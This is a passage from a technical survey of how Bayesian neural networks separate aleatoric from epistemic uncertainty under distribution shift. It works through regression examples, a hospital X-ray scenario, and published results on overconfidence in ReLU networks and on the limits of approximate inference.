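A point-estimate network can also flag the unfamiliar image. If it had given the image a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.95, its entropy would have been 0.67 nats, which is higher than the BNN's total. Its user would not have known whether the cause was noise or unfamiliarity, but would have had a reason to call a radiologist. Some other scores need no posterior, such as the distance between a new image and the training images in the network's internal representation. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of competing definitions, lists closeness to the training data as one definition of epistemic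 uncertainty.

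## Why should keeping the two apart help when the data change?

Researchers usually justify using BNNs under distribution shift by arguing that many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on inputs unlike the training data. This disagreement makes the BNN's uncertainty high, which gives the user a reason to be careful. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) describes this argument as a common motivation for Bayesian methods, although the paper's own experiments with near-exact posteriors contradicted it.

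### The argument in four premises

For a network that reads X-rays, the argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is higher on images unlike the training images.
2. The estimates that practical methods produce register this increase.
3. Ordinary noise does not contaminate those estimates.
4. Acting on the estimates reduces harm.

Premise 1 is about the exact posterior. It requires that weight settings which agree on the training images disagree on unfamiliar ones, and whether they do depends on what the model allows. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example where the premise holds perfectly. Every training input is $x = 0$, where the labels are fair coin flips. At $x = 1$ the label equals a hidden bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mutual information at $x = 1$ stays at 0.693 nats however many examples one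 collects at $x = 0$, but a single labelled example at $x = 1$ reduces it to zero. The premise holds here only because the model allows for a different relation at $x = 1$ before seeing any data. A model that assumed one label probability for both inputs would learn from the coin flips that it is 50%. The same 0.693 nats at $x = 1$ would then count as aleatoric, with almost no epistemic uncertainty.

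Premise 2 requires approximations that preserve the disagreement in the true posterior. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, epistemic uncertainty was low for large networks trained on few images. They had expected it to be highest there, because such networks can fit the data in the most ways. When they used epistemic uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, those networks had an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Young also proves that if training leads all members of an ensemble to the same predictions, their disagreement can shrink to zero while the true mutual information stays the same.

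Premise 3 matters because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a model assigned high epistemic uncertainty to a blurred X-ray of a familiar kind, the hospital would refer it to a radiologist, who could not reach a diagnosis from it either.

Premise 4 holds only if there is a better option than accepting the network's answer, such as a radiologist who has time to read unfamiliar images and reads them well. The estimate must also pick out images that the network gets wrong, since a new scanner may produce unusual images that the network still reads correctly. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that reasoning about uncertainty should start with the decision at hand. On this view, the value of a warning depends on what the user can do about it and how serious mistakes would be.

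### A model simple enough to solve exactly

Bayesian linear regression has an exact posterior, so it can illustrate the argument without any errors from approximation. Suppose $y = wx + \text{noise}$, with a single unknown weight $w$. The prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has a known variance of 0.25. There are ten training inputs, five at $x = -1$ and five at $x = 1$, so their squares sum to 10. For Gaussians, one adds the precisions (one divided by the variance) of the prior and the data:

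$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(w \mid D)} = \frac{1}{1} + \frac{\sum_n x_n^2}{0.25} = 1 + 40 = 41$$

The posterior variance of $w$ is therefore $1/41$. Multiplying $w$ by $x$ multiplies its variance by $x^2$, so the variance of a prediction is

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D) = \underbrace{0.25}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{x^2}{41}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

| Input | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total | 95% interval |
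|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 0.25 | 0.024 | 0.27 | ±1.03 |
| $x = 5$ | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.86 | ±1.82 |
| $x = 10$ | 0.25 | 2.44 | 2.69 | ±3.21 |

The epistemic part grows a hundredfold between $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, while the aleatoric part does not change. Suppose the data give a posterior mean of 0.976 for $w$, but the true slope is 1.1, so the average outcome at $x = 10$ is 11. The MAP solution is also 0.976, so a point-estimate model predicts 9.8. It accounts only for the noise, so its 95% interval runs from 8.8 to 10.7, which excludes 11. The Bayesian interval has the same centre but runs from 6.5 to 13.0, which includes 11.

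The example also shows that premise 3 needs careful wording. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.25, the posterior variance would be $1/11$ and the epistemic part at $x = 1$ would be 0.091, nearly four times as large. This increase is correct, because noisier data give less information about the slope. A good epistemic estimate should therefore rise with noise in the training data to the extent that the noise made learning harder, but not just because the outcome at a particular input is hard to predict.

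The epistemic uncertainty $x^2/41$ also depends on distance from the origin rather than distance from the training data. It is zero at $x = 0$ for any training set, because every line of the form $y = wx$ passes through the origin. A single training input at $x = 3.16$, whose square is about 10, would give the same epistemic uncertainty everywhere as the ten inputs above. The uncertainty would be zero at the origin, where there are no data, and 0.24 at the training input.

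### When the true relation bends

Now suppose the true relation is $y = x$ up to $x = 2$ and flat beyond that, so the average outcome is 2 for every larger input. The training inputs lie between −1 and 1, so the data contain no evidence of the bend. The posterior mean is again 0.976.

At $x = 5$ the model predicts 4.9, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 6.7. At $x = 10$ it predicts 9.8, with an interval from 6.5 to 13.0. The true average of 2 is outside both intervals. The interval widens, but the error grows faster, from about 3 standard deviations to nearly 5. The epistemic part correctly measures how much the slope could vary if the relation were a straight line. It does not include the possibility that the relation is not a straight line, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call model uncertainty.

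Collecting more data from the same range makes this worse. With 1,000 times as many training examples, the posterior variance falls to $1/40{,}001$ and the epistemic part at $x = 10$ falls from 2.44 to 0.0025. The interval then runs from about 9 to 11, even though the new data contain no information about inputs near 10.

A neural network can represent a bend, so it need not fail in this way. But how much the predictions from its different weight settings diverge far from the data still depends on its design and prior. In this example, epistemic uncertainty did rise on unfamiliar inputs, so a user would have done well to treat it as a warning to get a second opinion, but not to rely on the interval to contain the answer.

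### An early test on images

Kendall and Gal open their 2017 paper with a fatal crash in May 2016, in which a driver-assistance system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. They suggest that the system might have avoided the crash if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to its error.

To test whether epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar images, they took the network that estimates distances in Make3D's outdoor scenes and ran it on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. They did the same with a segmentation network, which had been trained on CamVid's road scenes to assign a class to every pixel. They also trained both networks on a quarter of the data. Each number below is an average over all pixels in the test images, and only numbers for the same task are comparable.

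| Task and training data | Test data | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth, all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Depth, a quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Depth, a quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Segmentation, all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation, all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |
| Segmentation, a quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
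| Segmentation, a quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |

When the dataset changed, the epistemic estimate of models trained on the full training sets rose by 75% for depth and almost ninefold for segmentation. This supports premises 1 and 2, at least for a drastic change such as from streets to rooms.

Kendall and Gal also concluded that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar data, which holds for their depth network but not for their segmentation network, where it more than doubled on indoor scenes, from 0.111 to 0.264. Indoor scenes may be harder to label, but the network was not trained on any, so it had no data from which to learn how noisy their labels are. Its "aleatoric" output on these images is therefore an extrapolation.

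The absolute numbers are also hard to interpret. The depth network trained on a quarter of Make3D had a higher epistemic estimate on familiar scenes (7.73) than the one trained on all of it had on unfamiliar scenes (4.87), so an alarm threshold chosen for one network may be useless for another. The experiment also could not test premise 4, because Kendall and Gal reported only average uncertainties on the new dataset, not the networks' errors.

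### Averaging changes the prediction, but reporting the split does not

A BNN might help under shift in two ways that are easy to confuse. It averages over weight settings, which changes the prediction, and it can report aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, which adds information without changing the prediction.

In the earlier scanner example, averaging lowered the unfamiliar X-ray's probability of pneumonia from 0.95 to 0.675. A posterior in which every weight setting gives 0.675 would make the same prediction, but its epistemic part would be zero instead of 0.26 nats. Two BNNs with the same averaged prediction for every image have the same accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE, however differently they split the uncertainty.

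If a BNN is more accurate or better calibrated than a point-estimate network on shifted data, that is evidence that averaging over weights helps, not that separating the two kinds of uncertainty does. Averaging can also make predictions worse, as it did in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments with near-exact inference.

The split is also redundant for many decisions. Write $C(a, y)$ for the cost of action $a$ when the diagnosis turns out to be $y$. The expected cost for a patient with image $x$ is

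$$\sum_y C(a, y)\, p(y \mid x, D)$$

which contains only the averaged prediction. Suppose that leaving a case of pneumonia untreated costs ten times as much as treating a healthy patient. The doctor should then treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/11, or about 9%. A probability of 0.675 is far above that, whether it came from noise or from disagreement.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty can matter when a decision depends on several outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters of a coin. One is sure that the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, so all of its uncertainty is aleatoric. The other gives a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third chance that it always lands tails, so all of its uncertainty is epistemic. Both give the next toss a one-third chance of tails, so predictions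 about one toss at a time cannot reveal the difference. But the first forecaster gives three tails in a row a chance of 1/27, and the second gives it 1/3.

Wen and colleagues then consider a service that recommends two films to a user who could be either of two types. Two of the films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the user, the highest of any film. Two others each have only a 50% chance, but one is almost certain to please the first type of user and the other the second type. To maximise the chance that the user likes at least one film, the service should recommend the second pair. It can identify this pair only from predictions about both films together.

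Single and joint predictions can also improve separately. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) added a small extra network to an image classifier to represent epistemic uncertainty. This hardly changed the quality of the classifier's predictions about single images, but its joint predictions became better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks. The combined model had fewer weights than two members of that ensemble.

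Separating the two uncertainties can also help when the user can get more information. A radiologist may be as unsure as the network about a blurred image, but may easily read one from a scanner unfamiliar to the network. High epistemic uncertainty therefore suggests that referring the image to a radiologist is worthwhile.

Finally, a user may take a high epistemic part as a sign that the averaged probability itself is unreliable. People who say that the split makes BNNs robust usually have this use in mind, but it does not follow from Bayesian theory. If the prior and the model are right, the averaged probability of 0.675 already accounts fully for the disagreement among the weight settings, so there is no reason to discount it further. Treating a high epistemic part as a warning assumes that the weight settings tend to disagree where the model's assumptions fail, which has to be tested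 empirically.

### Which shifts can epistemic uncertainty register?

For a given model and prior, the epistemic part $I(y; w \mid x, D)$ depends only on the new image $x$ and the training data $D$. It does not depend on diagnoses made at Hospital B, so an image that appears at both hospitals gets the same epistemic estimate at both, even if the correct probability of pneumonia differs.

| Change at Hospital B | Correct probability for a given image | Epistemic estimate for that image |
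|---|---|---|
| New scanner (covariate shift) | Same | Same, but new kinds of image may get higher estimates |
| Pneumonia recorded only after a laboratory test (concept shift) | Different | Same |
| More patients with pneumonia (label shift) | Different | Same |
| A hurried reader makes more errors (label noise) | Different | Same |

The epistemic estimate can signal a change only under covariate shift or for OOD inputs, because only then does the image itself contain evidence of the change. Even then, the change may not make the predictions worse. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) illustrates this with logistic regression, a model in which the probability of a label rises smoothly from 0 to 1 along a single input. A model trained on data near the point where the probability crosses 50% also predicts well at the extremes, where the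 label is nearly certain, but a model trained only on data at the extremes does badly in the middle. A score based on distance from the training data would flag the new inputs in both cases. Disagreement between weight settings can in principle avoid flagging the extremes unnecessarily, because settings that agree on where the crossing point lies also agree about the extremes.

Under label shift, the 20% probability of pneumonia from the earlier example should become about 67% at Hospital B, but neither part of the BNN's uncertainty changes for that image. The average epistemic estimate over all patients may change, because images with signs of pneumonia are now more common and may have higher or lower estimates than the others. An alarm based on that average could go off without showing what had happened or how to correct for it.

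Correcting the probabilities requires the ratio of new to old class frequencies, as in the formula for adjusting a posterior in *Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026), and an ordinary posterior does not contain that ratio. *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators* (2023) estimates the new frequencies, and the uncertainty about them, with a separate Bayesian model that uses a trained classifier's outputs on labelled data and on unlabelled data from the new setting. This method assumes that each class looks the same as before, which may be false if the two datasets come from very different conditions.

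The aleatoric estimate does not change either when the images are familiar but the label noise is new. It describes the noise in Hospital A's labels, so it is too low for the hurried reader's labels at Hospital B, and we could detect this error only by using those Hospital B labels.

### When the posterior narrows on a wrong answer

A model is misspecified if no setting of its weights matches the true relation, as when a straight line is used to model a relation that bends. Misspecification can cause problems even without a shift. Domingos (2000), in *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem*, combined sets of classification rules by Bayesian model averaging. This method had consistently higher error rates than simpler ones such as bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and lets the models vote. He attributed the higher error rates to a marked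 tendency to overfit.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the results were not surprising. In his view, Bayesian averaging softly selects one true model rather than combining models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues later drew the same contrast between Bayesian averaging and deep ensembles. In Minka's example, three circles overlap, and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. Each of the three available models uses a single circle to classify points. An equal vote among the models is always right. But one circle fits slightly better than the others, so the posterior shifts towards its model as data accumulate, and the averaged prediction becomes less accurate.

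Even a tiny difference in error rate can make one model far more probable than another. Minka mentions models with error rates of 20% and 19.99%. On 100,000 examples, the worse model makes about ten more errors. If both models give 80% probability to the label they predict, each extra error multiplies the odds in favour of the better model by four. Ten extra errors make those odds about a million to one, although the two models are equally good for any practical purpose.

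Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces the problem to what the Bayesian posterior optimises. The posterior minimises a bound on the average of the models' individual losses, although the loss of their averaged prediction can be lower. It therefore favours models that predict well individually, and with enough data it puts all its weight on the single best one. This is optimal if the model class is correctly specified, but otherwise a mixture of models may predict better.

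In one of Masegosa's examples, a linear regression assumes less noise than the data contain. The exact posterior concentrates on the best line, so its predictions are too confident. Masegosa proposes subtracting from the loss a measure of how much the models' predictions vary, so that training favors varied predictions. In the linear example, the new posterior spreads over lines of different heights, and the averaged prediction matches the data better. The method also worked for most of the small neural networks Masegosa tested. But for classifying CIFAR-10 images, none of the variational methods, including Masegosa's, beat the MAP solution.

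This makes the epistemic part a poor measure of how wrong the model might be. Once the posterior has narrowed, the plausible weight settings give nearly the same predictions, so the epistemic part is close to zero whether those predictions are correct or only the least wrong the model can make. Masegosa's remedy improves the prediction by making the weight settings differ in slope and height, even though the data have already determined both. The variance between them then partly represents noise, so improving the prediction can make the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty less meaningful.

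Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this problem from the one in their own experiments, where the posterior did not narrow enough. They point out that their models contained a reasonable solution, because the MAP solution performed well under the same shifts.

### Adding unlabelled data from the new setting

Hospital B will often have many X-rays before it has confirmed diagnoses for them. A standard BNN cannot learn from these images because, as *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) notes, observing any number of unlabelled inputs leaves the posterior over the weights unchanged. Its predictive uncertainty can still differ from one input to another. In the linear regression above, the epistemic part of the prediction went from 0.024 to 2.44 while the posterior variance stayed at $1/41$. Slavutsky and Blei's claim that a new input does not affect predictive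 uncertainty, which they infer from the unchanged posterior, is therefore too strong.

Chan, Alaa and colleagues (2020), in *Unlabelled Data Improves Bayesian Uncertainty Calibration under Covariate Shift*, accept that an exact Bayesian model with a suitable prior should ignore unlabelled data. Their method is meant to correct approximate posteriors, which tend to be overconfident under shift. It modifies Monte Carlo dropout by using a second network to set the dropout rate for each input. Training adds a penalty that favours low predictive variance on labelled data from the old setting and high variance on unlabelled data from the new one. These effects compete where the two sets of data overlap, so the variance should rise mostly for inputs that are common in the new setting and rare in the old.

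They trained networks to predict mortality from prostate cancer on 240,486 patients in the United States and tested them on 10,086 patients in Britain. They used AUROC to measure how well the standard deviation of the predictions detected errors. The AUROC was 0.730 for ordinary Monte Carlo dropout, 0.782 for an ensemble of ten networks and 0.857 for the new method. A version with the flexible dropout rates but without the unlabelled British data reached 0.808, so more than half of the new method's gain over ordinary dropout did not depend on that data.

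The errors also occurred where premise 1 implies they would. The average age at diagnosis was 66 for the American patients, 70 for the British patients and 74 for those whose outcome the network predicted wrongly.

Chan and colleagues also estimated how many more patients would correctly receive treatment if doctors acted on the uncertainty. They supposed that doctors treat patients whose risk is above 15%, and that an expert reviews any patient whose 95% interval reaches that level. The increase was 189 patients with the new method, compared with 8 for ordinary dropout and 8 for the ensemble. They assumed that the expert is always right, and they did not count the reviews of patients who did not need treatment.

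Later proposals change the Bayesian model itself. *Training on Test Data* adds the new inputs to the model and assumes that the same classifier produces the labels in both settings. *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) uses a prior that depends partly on the unlabelled data, for a network used in one new setting after another.

Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on the new input as well as the training inputs. For each setting of the weights, they add up the log probabilities of every possible label at all of these inputs. With two labels, an input contributes −1.39 to this sum if the probabilities are 50% and 50%, and −4.62 if they are 99% and 1%, so the prior favours weights that make uncertain predictions. The training labels then pull the posterior back towards confident predictions where there are data. Because they have no data from the new setting,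 they prepare for shifts by training on many small random samples of the original data, some of which happen to differ from the full dataset.

Their method had the highest accuracy in all six of their image experiments, which used blurred or low-contrast photographs and faces with a different mix of attributes. But they compared it only with three methods based on distance from the training data, not with deep ensembles or ordinary BNNs.

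All of these methods for covariate shift assume that the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If Hospital B records pneumonia only after a positive laboratory test, unlabelled X-rays will not reveal this rule, however many there are. Detecting its effect requires comparing the network's predictions with diagnoses made at Hospital B.

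## Does epistemic uncertainty grow away from the training data?

The argument for BNNs under shift assumes that the exact posterior is more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones, and that practical approximations preserve this difference. An input can be unfamiliar because it lies far outside the range of the training data or in a gap between clusters of training examples. Researchers have proved results about both cases, mostly for small or simplified networks.

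### Far outside the data

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ordinary ReLU networks become overconfident far from the data. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and is linear within each one. Multiplying all of an image's pixel values by a growing factor moves the image along a ray away from the origin, and the ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on the logits change at constant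 rates, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit, and the softmax probability of that logit's class tends to 1. This happens along almost every ray, provided that no two logits have identical slopes in a region. Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, only slows it down.

Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. The theorem does not apply directly to real images, because their pixel values have a maximum. But when the researchers moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, all the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images.

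By contrast, networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored example, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proposed adding to the training set noise images altered to provoke high confidence, and penalising any confidence on them. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average confidence on such noise from 100% to 11%, close to the minimum of 10% for ten classes, without raising the test error. The method needs no posterior, but scaling the images far enough still produced 99.9% confidence.

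### A Gaussian over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked whether a posterior over the weights would help. They studied networks with two classes, where a single logit determines the probability through the function $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the weights of the last layer have a Gaussian distribution, the logit for a given input is also Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average of the sigmoid over a Gaussian has no exact formula. But the sigmoid closely resembles the cumulative probability curve of a Gaussian (the probit function), for which the average is exact. Substituting one curve for the other and then converting back gives

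$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v}}\right)$$

The denominator shrinks the logit towards zero but never changes its sign. If $m$ is the MAP solution's logit, the predicted label stays the same, so the network becomes less confident without losing accuracy.

Suppose the logit's mean is $2d$ at distance $d$ from the origin, and its variance is $4d^2$. The numerator and the square root both eventually grow in proportion to $d$, so their ratio approaches $2/\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 1.60$ and the confidence approaches about 0.83. The table compares this with the MAP solution and with two other variances.

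| Distance $d$ | MAP solution | Variance $4d^2$ | Variance $0.04d^2$ | Variance $4d^2 + d^3/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.829 | 0.9998 | 0.791 |
| 50 | above 0.9999999 | 0.831 | 0.9999999 | 0.669 |
| 1,000 | above 0.9999999 | 0.831 | 0.9999999 | 0.543 |

With a variance of $0.04d^2$, the confidence still has a limit below 1, but that limit is 0.9999999. A model with bounded confidence can therefore still be almost certain of its predictions far from the training data.

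Far from the data, nearly every draw of the weights gives a very large or very negative logit, and so a probability close to 1 or 0. The aleatoric part therefore shrinks to zero, and any remaining uncertainty comes from disagreement between draws about the logit's sign. With a variance of $4d^2$, the mean is one standard deviation above zero, so 84% of draws favour one class and 16% the other. The exact limit of the averaged probability is thus 0.84, which makes the formula's 0.83 slightly low. The epistemic part tends to 0.44 nats, out of a possible 0.69. With a variance of $0.04d^2$, the mean is ten standard deviations above zero, so nearly all draws agree and the epistemic part tends to a value very close to zero.

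Kristiadi and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. If the last layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the confidence far from the data is at most

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction that the posterior determines best. In a layer with hundreds of weights, the data may determine at least one direction very precisely, and the bound is then so close to 1 that it guarantees almost nothing. The actual confidence may be much lower than the bound.

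A wider prior lowers confidence far from the training data, but also on familiar inputs. The researchers chose the prior's width after training by rewarding accurate probabilities on held-out data and high entropy on noise images. Part of the resulting uncertainty therefore comes from tuning the prior on artificial unfamiliar inputs, not from Bayes' rule alone.

Their theorem covers only two-class classification, but they also tested networks with more classes. On noise scaled up by a factor of 2,000, a last-layer Laplace approximation lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. It lowered an MNIST network's average confidence only from 100.0% to 99.9%. A Laplace approximation over all the layers, which takes more computation, lowered the MNIST network's confidence to 55.6%.

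### Adding the missing variance

The confidence levels off because the logit's standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace this to the finite number of ReLU units. Each unit adds uncertainty about a slope, so the variance grows with the square of the distance along the ray. If new units kept switching on as the distance increased, each with an uncertain weight, the variance would grow with the cube of the distance.

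Their repair adds the effect of infinitely many such units to a trained network without changing the mean of each logit. Along one input dimension, the extra variance is $s^2 d^3/3$, where $s^2$ is an adjustable constant. The last column of the table uses $s^2 = 1$. The confidence now falls towards 0.5, because the mean grows like $d$ but the standard deviation grows like $d^{1.5}$. With any number of classes, the probabilities approach equality as $d$ grows.

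Near the data, the extra variance is too small to have much effect. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added the same construction to the network's hidden layers, where an unfamiliar image may lie far from the training images even if its pixel values are ordinary. This improved detection of unfamiliar images, but calibration on familiar data became slightly worse when they tuned the added variance on noise images.

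In the method's basic form, the extra variance depends on distance from the origin and is zero at the origin. The method places the origin in the middle of the training data. If the data form two clusters with the origin halfway between them, the method adds the least variance in the gap between the clusters.

### Between clusters of data

When the training inputs lie in two clusters, many different curves can fit the data in both and diverge between them, so epistemic uncertainty should be high for inputs in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that two of the most popular approximate inference methods cannot represent this high uncertainty in ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

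The result for mean-field Gaussians concerns the variance of the network's output $f$. If $p$ and $q$ lie on opposite sides of the origin, and $r$ is a point on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the variance is 0.01 in both clusters, it is at most 0.02 in the part of the gap that the theorem covers, however wide the gap is. Monte Carlo dropout has a tighter limit if it does not drop the inputs. Its variance at any point between two others is at most the larger of the variances at those two. Both results hold for every setting of the approximation, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot raise the variance above these limits.

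A small example shows why. Take a network with one input and three hidden units:

$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Setting $w_1 = h$, $w_2 = -2h$ and $w_3 = h$ gives a tent-shaped function with zeros at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ and height $h$ at $x = 0$. If the data fix the function at $-1$ and $1$ but do not constrain $h$, the posterior can have no uncertainty at those two points and some uncertainty between them. When $h$ has a variance of 1, the output's variance is 0 at $x = -1$, 1 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = 1$.

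This works only because the three weights vary together and their effects cancel at $x = 1$. A mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent. With the same individual variances of 1, 4 and 1, the output's variance becomes 0, 1 and 8. To make the variance zero at $x = 1$, the approximation would have to fix both $w_1$ and $w_2$. But $w_1$ alone determines the output at $x = 0$, so fixing it would also remove the uncertainty in the middle.

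Foong and colleagues then fitted networks with 50 hidden units to two clusters of points. With HMC, the output varied much more in the gap than near the data. With mean-field and dropout, it varied no more in the gap than at the clusters. Premise 1 therefore held in this test, but premise 2 failed.

Deeper networks are less restricted: with two hidden layers, both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, again provided dropout is not applied to the inputs. But training does not necessarily find the right pattern, and variational inference in deeper networks still often underestimated the uncertainty in the gap. The available remedy is an approximation that lets weights depend on each other. This rules out a Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of its matrix $H$, which also treats the weights as independent.

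The problem matters most when there are few input dimensions, as in maps or time series, where new points often fall between old ones.

### What the prior allows

A better approximation only helps if the exact posterior is more uncertain away from the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, dispute the common assumption that this holds. For example, a model might allow only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Enough data from a limited range of inputs will show that $g$ is the right function. The posterior is then certain everywhere, including far from the data. The inference is correct, because the model ruled out all other functions from the start.

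Real networks can represent far more functions, but the prior still determines how they behave where there are no data. A prior over weights implies a prior over functions, and this function-space prior determines how much an observation at one input reveals about the output at another. In the limit of infinitely many hidden units, a BNN with a suitable prior becomes a Gaussian process, for which one can compute the posterior exactly. The kernel $k(x, x')$ of a Gaussian process is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ before seeing any data. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $s^2$, the variance at $x$ is

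$$k(x, x) - \frac{k(x, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + s^2}$$

The subtracted term is how much the observation reduces the variance at $x$. With the radial basis function (RBF) kernel $k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the variance is 0.09 at the training input, 0.67 one unit away and 0.9999 three units away. The uncertainty returns to its prior level as the distance from the data grows, as premise 1 requires.

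ReLU networks have a different kernel, which depends on the sizes of the two inputs and the angle between them rather than the distance between them. For a network with one positive input, one hidden layer and no bias terms, the kernel is a constant times $x x'$. The straight line $y = wx$ in the earlier regression example has the same kernel, so the uncertainty again depends on the input's distance from the origin, not its distance from the data.

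The results are less clear-cut for networks with biases and more inputs. Foong and colleagues' HMC networks became uncertain between clusters of training data, so a ReLU prior can allow this. But D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernels of common network designs often produce uncertainty that does not follow the distribution of the training inputs, and that HMC in networks of ordinary width behaves the same way. The prior also governs any weights that the data do not constrain, such as those attached to pixels that are black in every training image.

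One solution is to choose a network whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel, and networks with cosine activations come close. But D'Angelo and Henning argue that a network that is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs may generalise less well. Suppose a designer builds in the assumption that the overall brightness of an X-ray does not affect the diagnosis. The network can then apply what it has learned to darker images from a new scanner, but it will be equally confident about images so dark that nobody could read them. A model with an RBF kernel does not make this assumption, so it is uncertain about both kinds of image but can't make useful predictions for either.

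### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

In Young's coin example, the exact posterior does stay uncertain. Labels at $x = 0$ are fair coin flips, and the label at $x = 1$ equals a hidden bit. Any sequence of $N$ flips at $x = 0$ has probability $2^{-N}$ whether the bit is 0 or 1, so by Bayes' rule these flips never change the odds on the bit. The label at $x = 1$ therefore stays uncertain until somebody observes one there.

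This creates a conflict between the definition and the measure of epistemic uncertainty, which researchers usually treat as equivalent. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove, and usually measured as the mutual information between the label and the unknown model. In the example, the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats, so all the uncertainty is epistemic by that measure. But no amount of training data reduces it, so by the definition it has to be aleatoric. Yet the aleatoric part is exactly zero, since anybody who knew the hidden bit would know the label. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the definition and the measure.

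The proposed solution is to say which data one has in mind, which gives three categories:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the hidden bit were known.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source.

The distinction affects which data a hospital should collect. More X-rays from Hospital A will help if the network is unsure about a rare condition that Hospital A sometimes sees, but not if it is unsure how pneumonia looks on a scanner that Hospital A does not own. In that case, a few labelled images from that scanner might help.

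In practice, the last two categories differ by degree. Suppose one training input in a thousand falls at $x = 1$. A dataset of 100 examples has a 90% chance of containing no such input, and the expected epistemic uncertainty there is still 0.63 nats. With 10,000 examples, it is practically zero. The conflict is exact only when the training data never include the new kind of input, but it may be nearly exact when the dataset is small.

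More data can even increase epistemic uncertainty. Write $J$ for the unknown model, $Y$ for the label one wants to predict and $Z$ for a new observation. Young shows that the expected reduction in epistemic uncertainty is

$$I(J; Z \mid D) - I(J; Z \mid Y, D)$$

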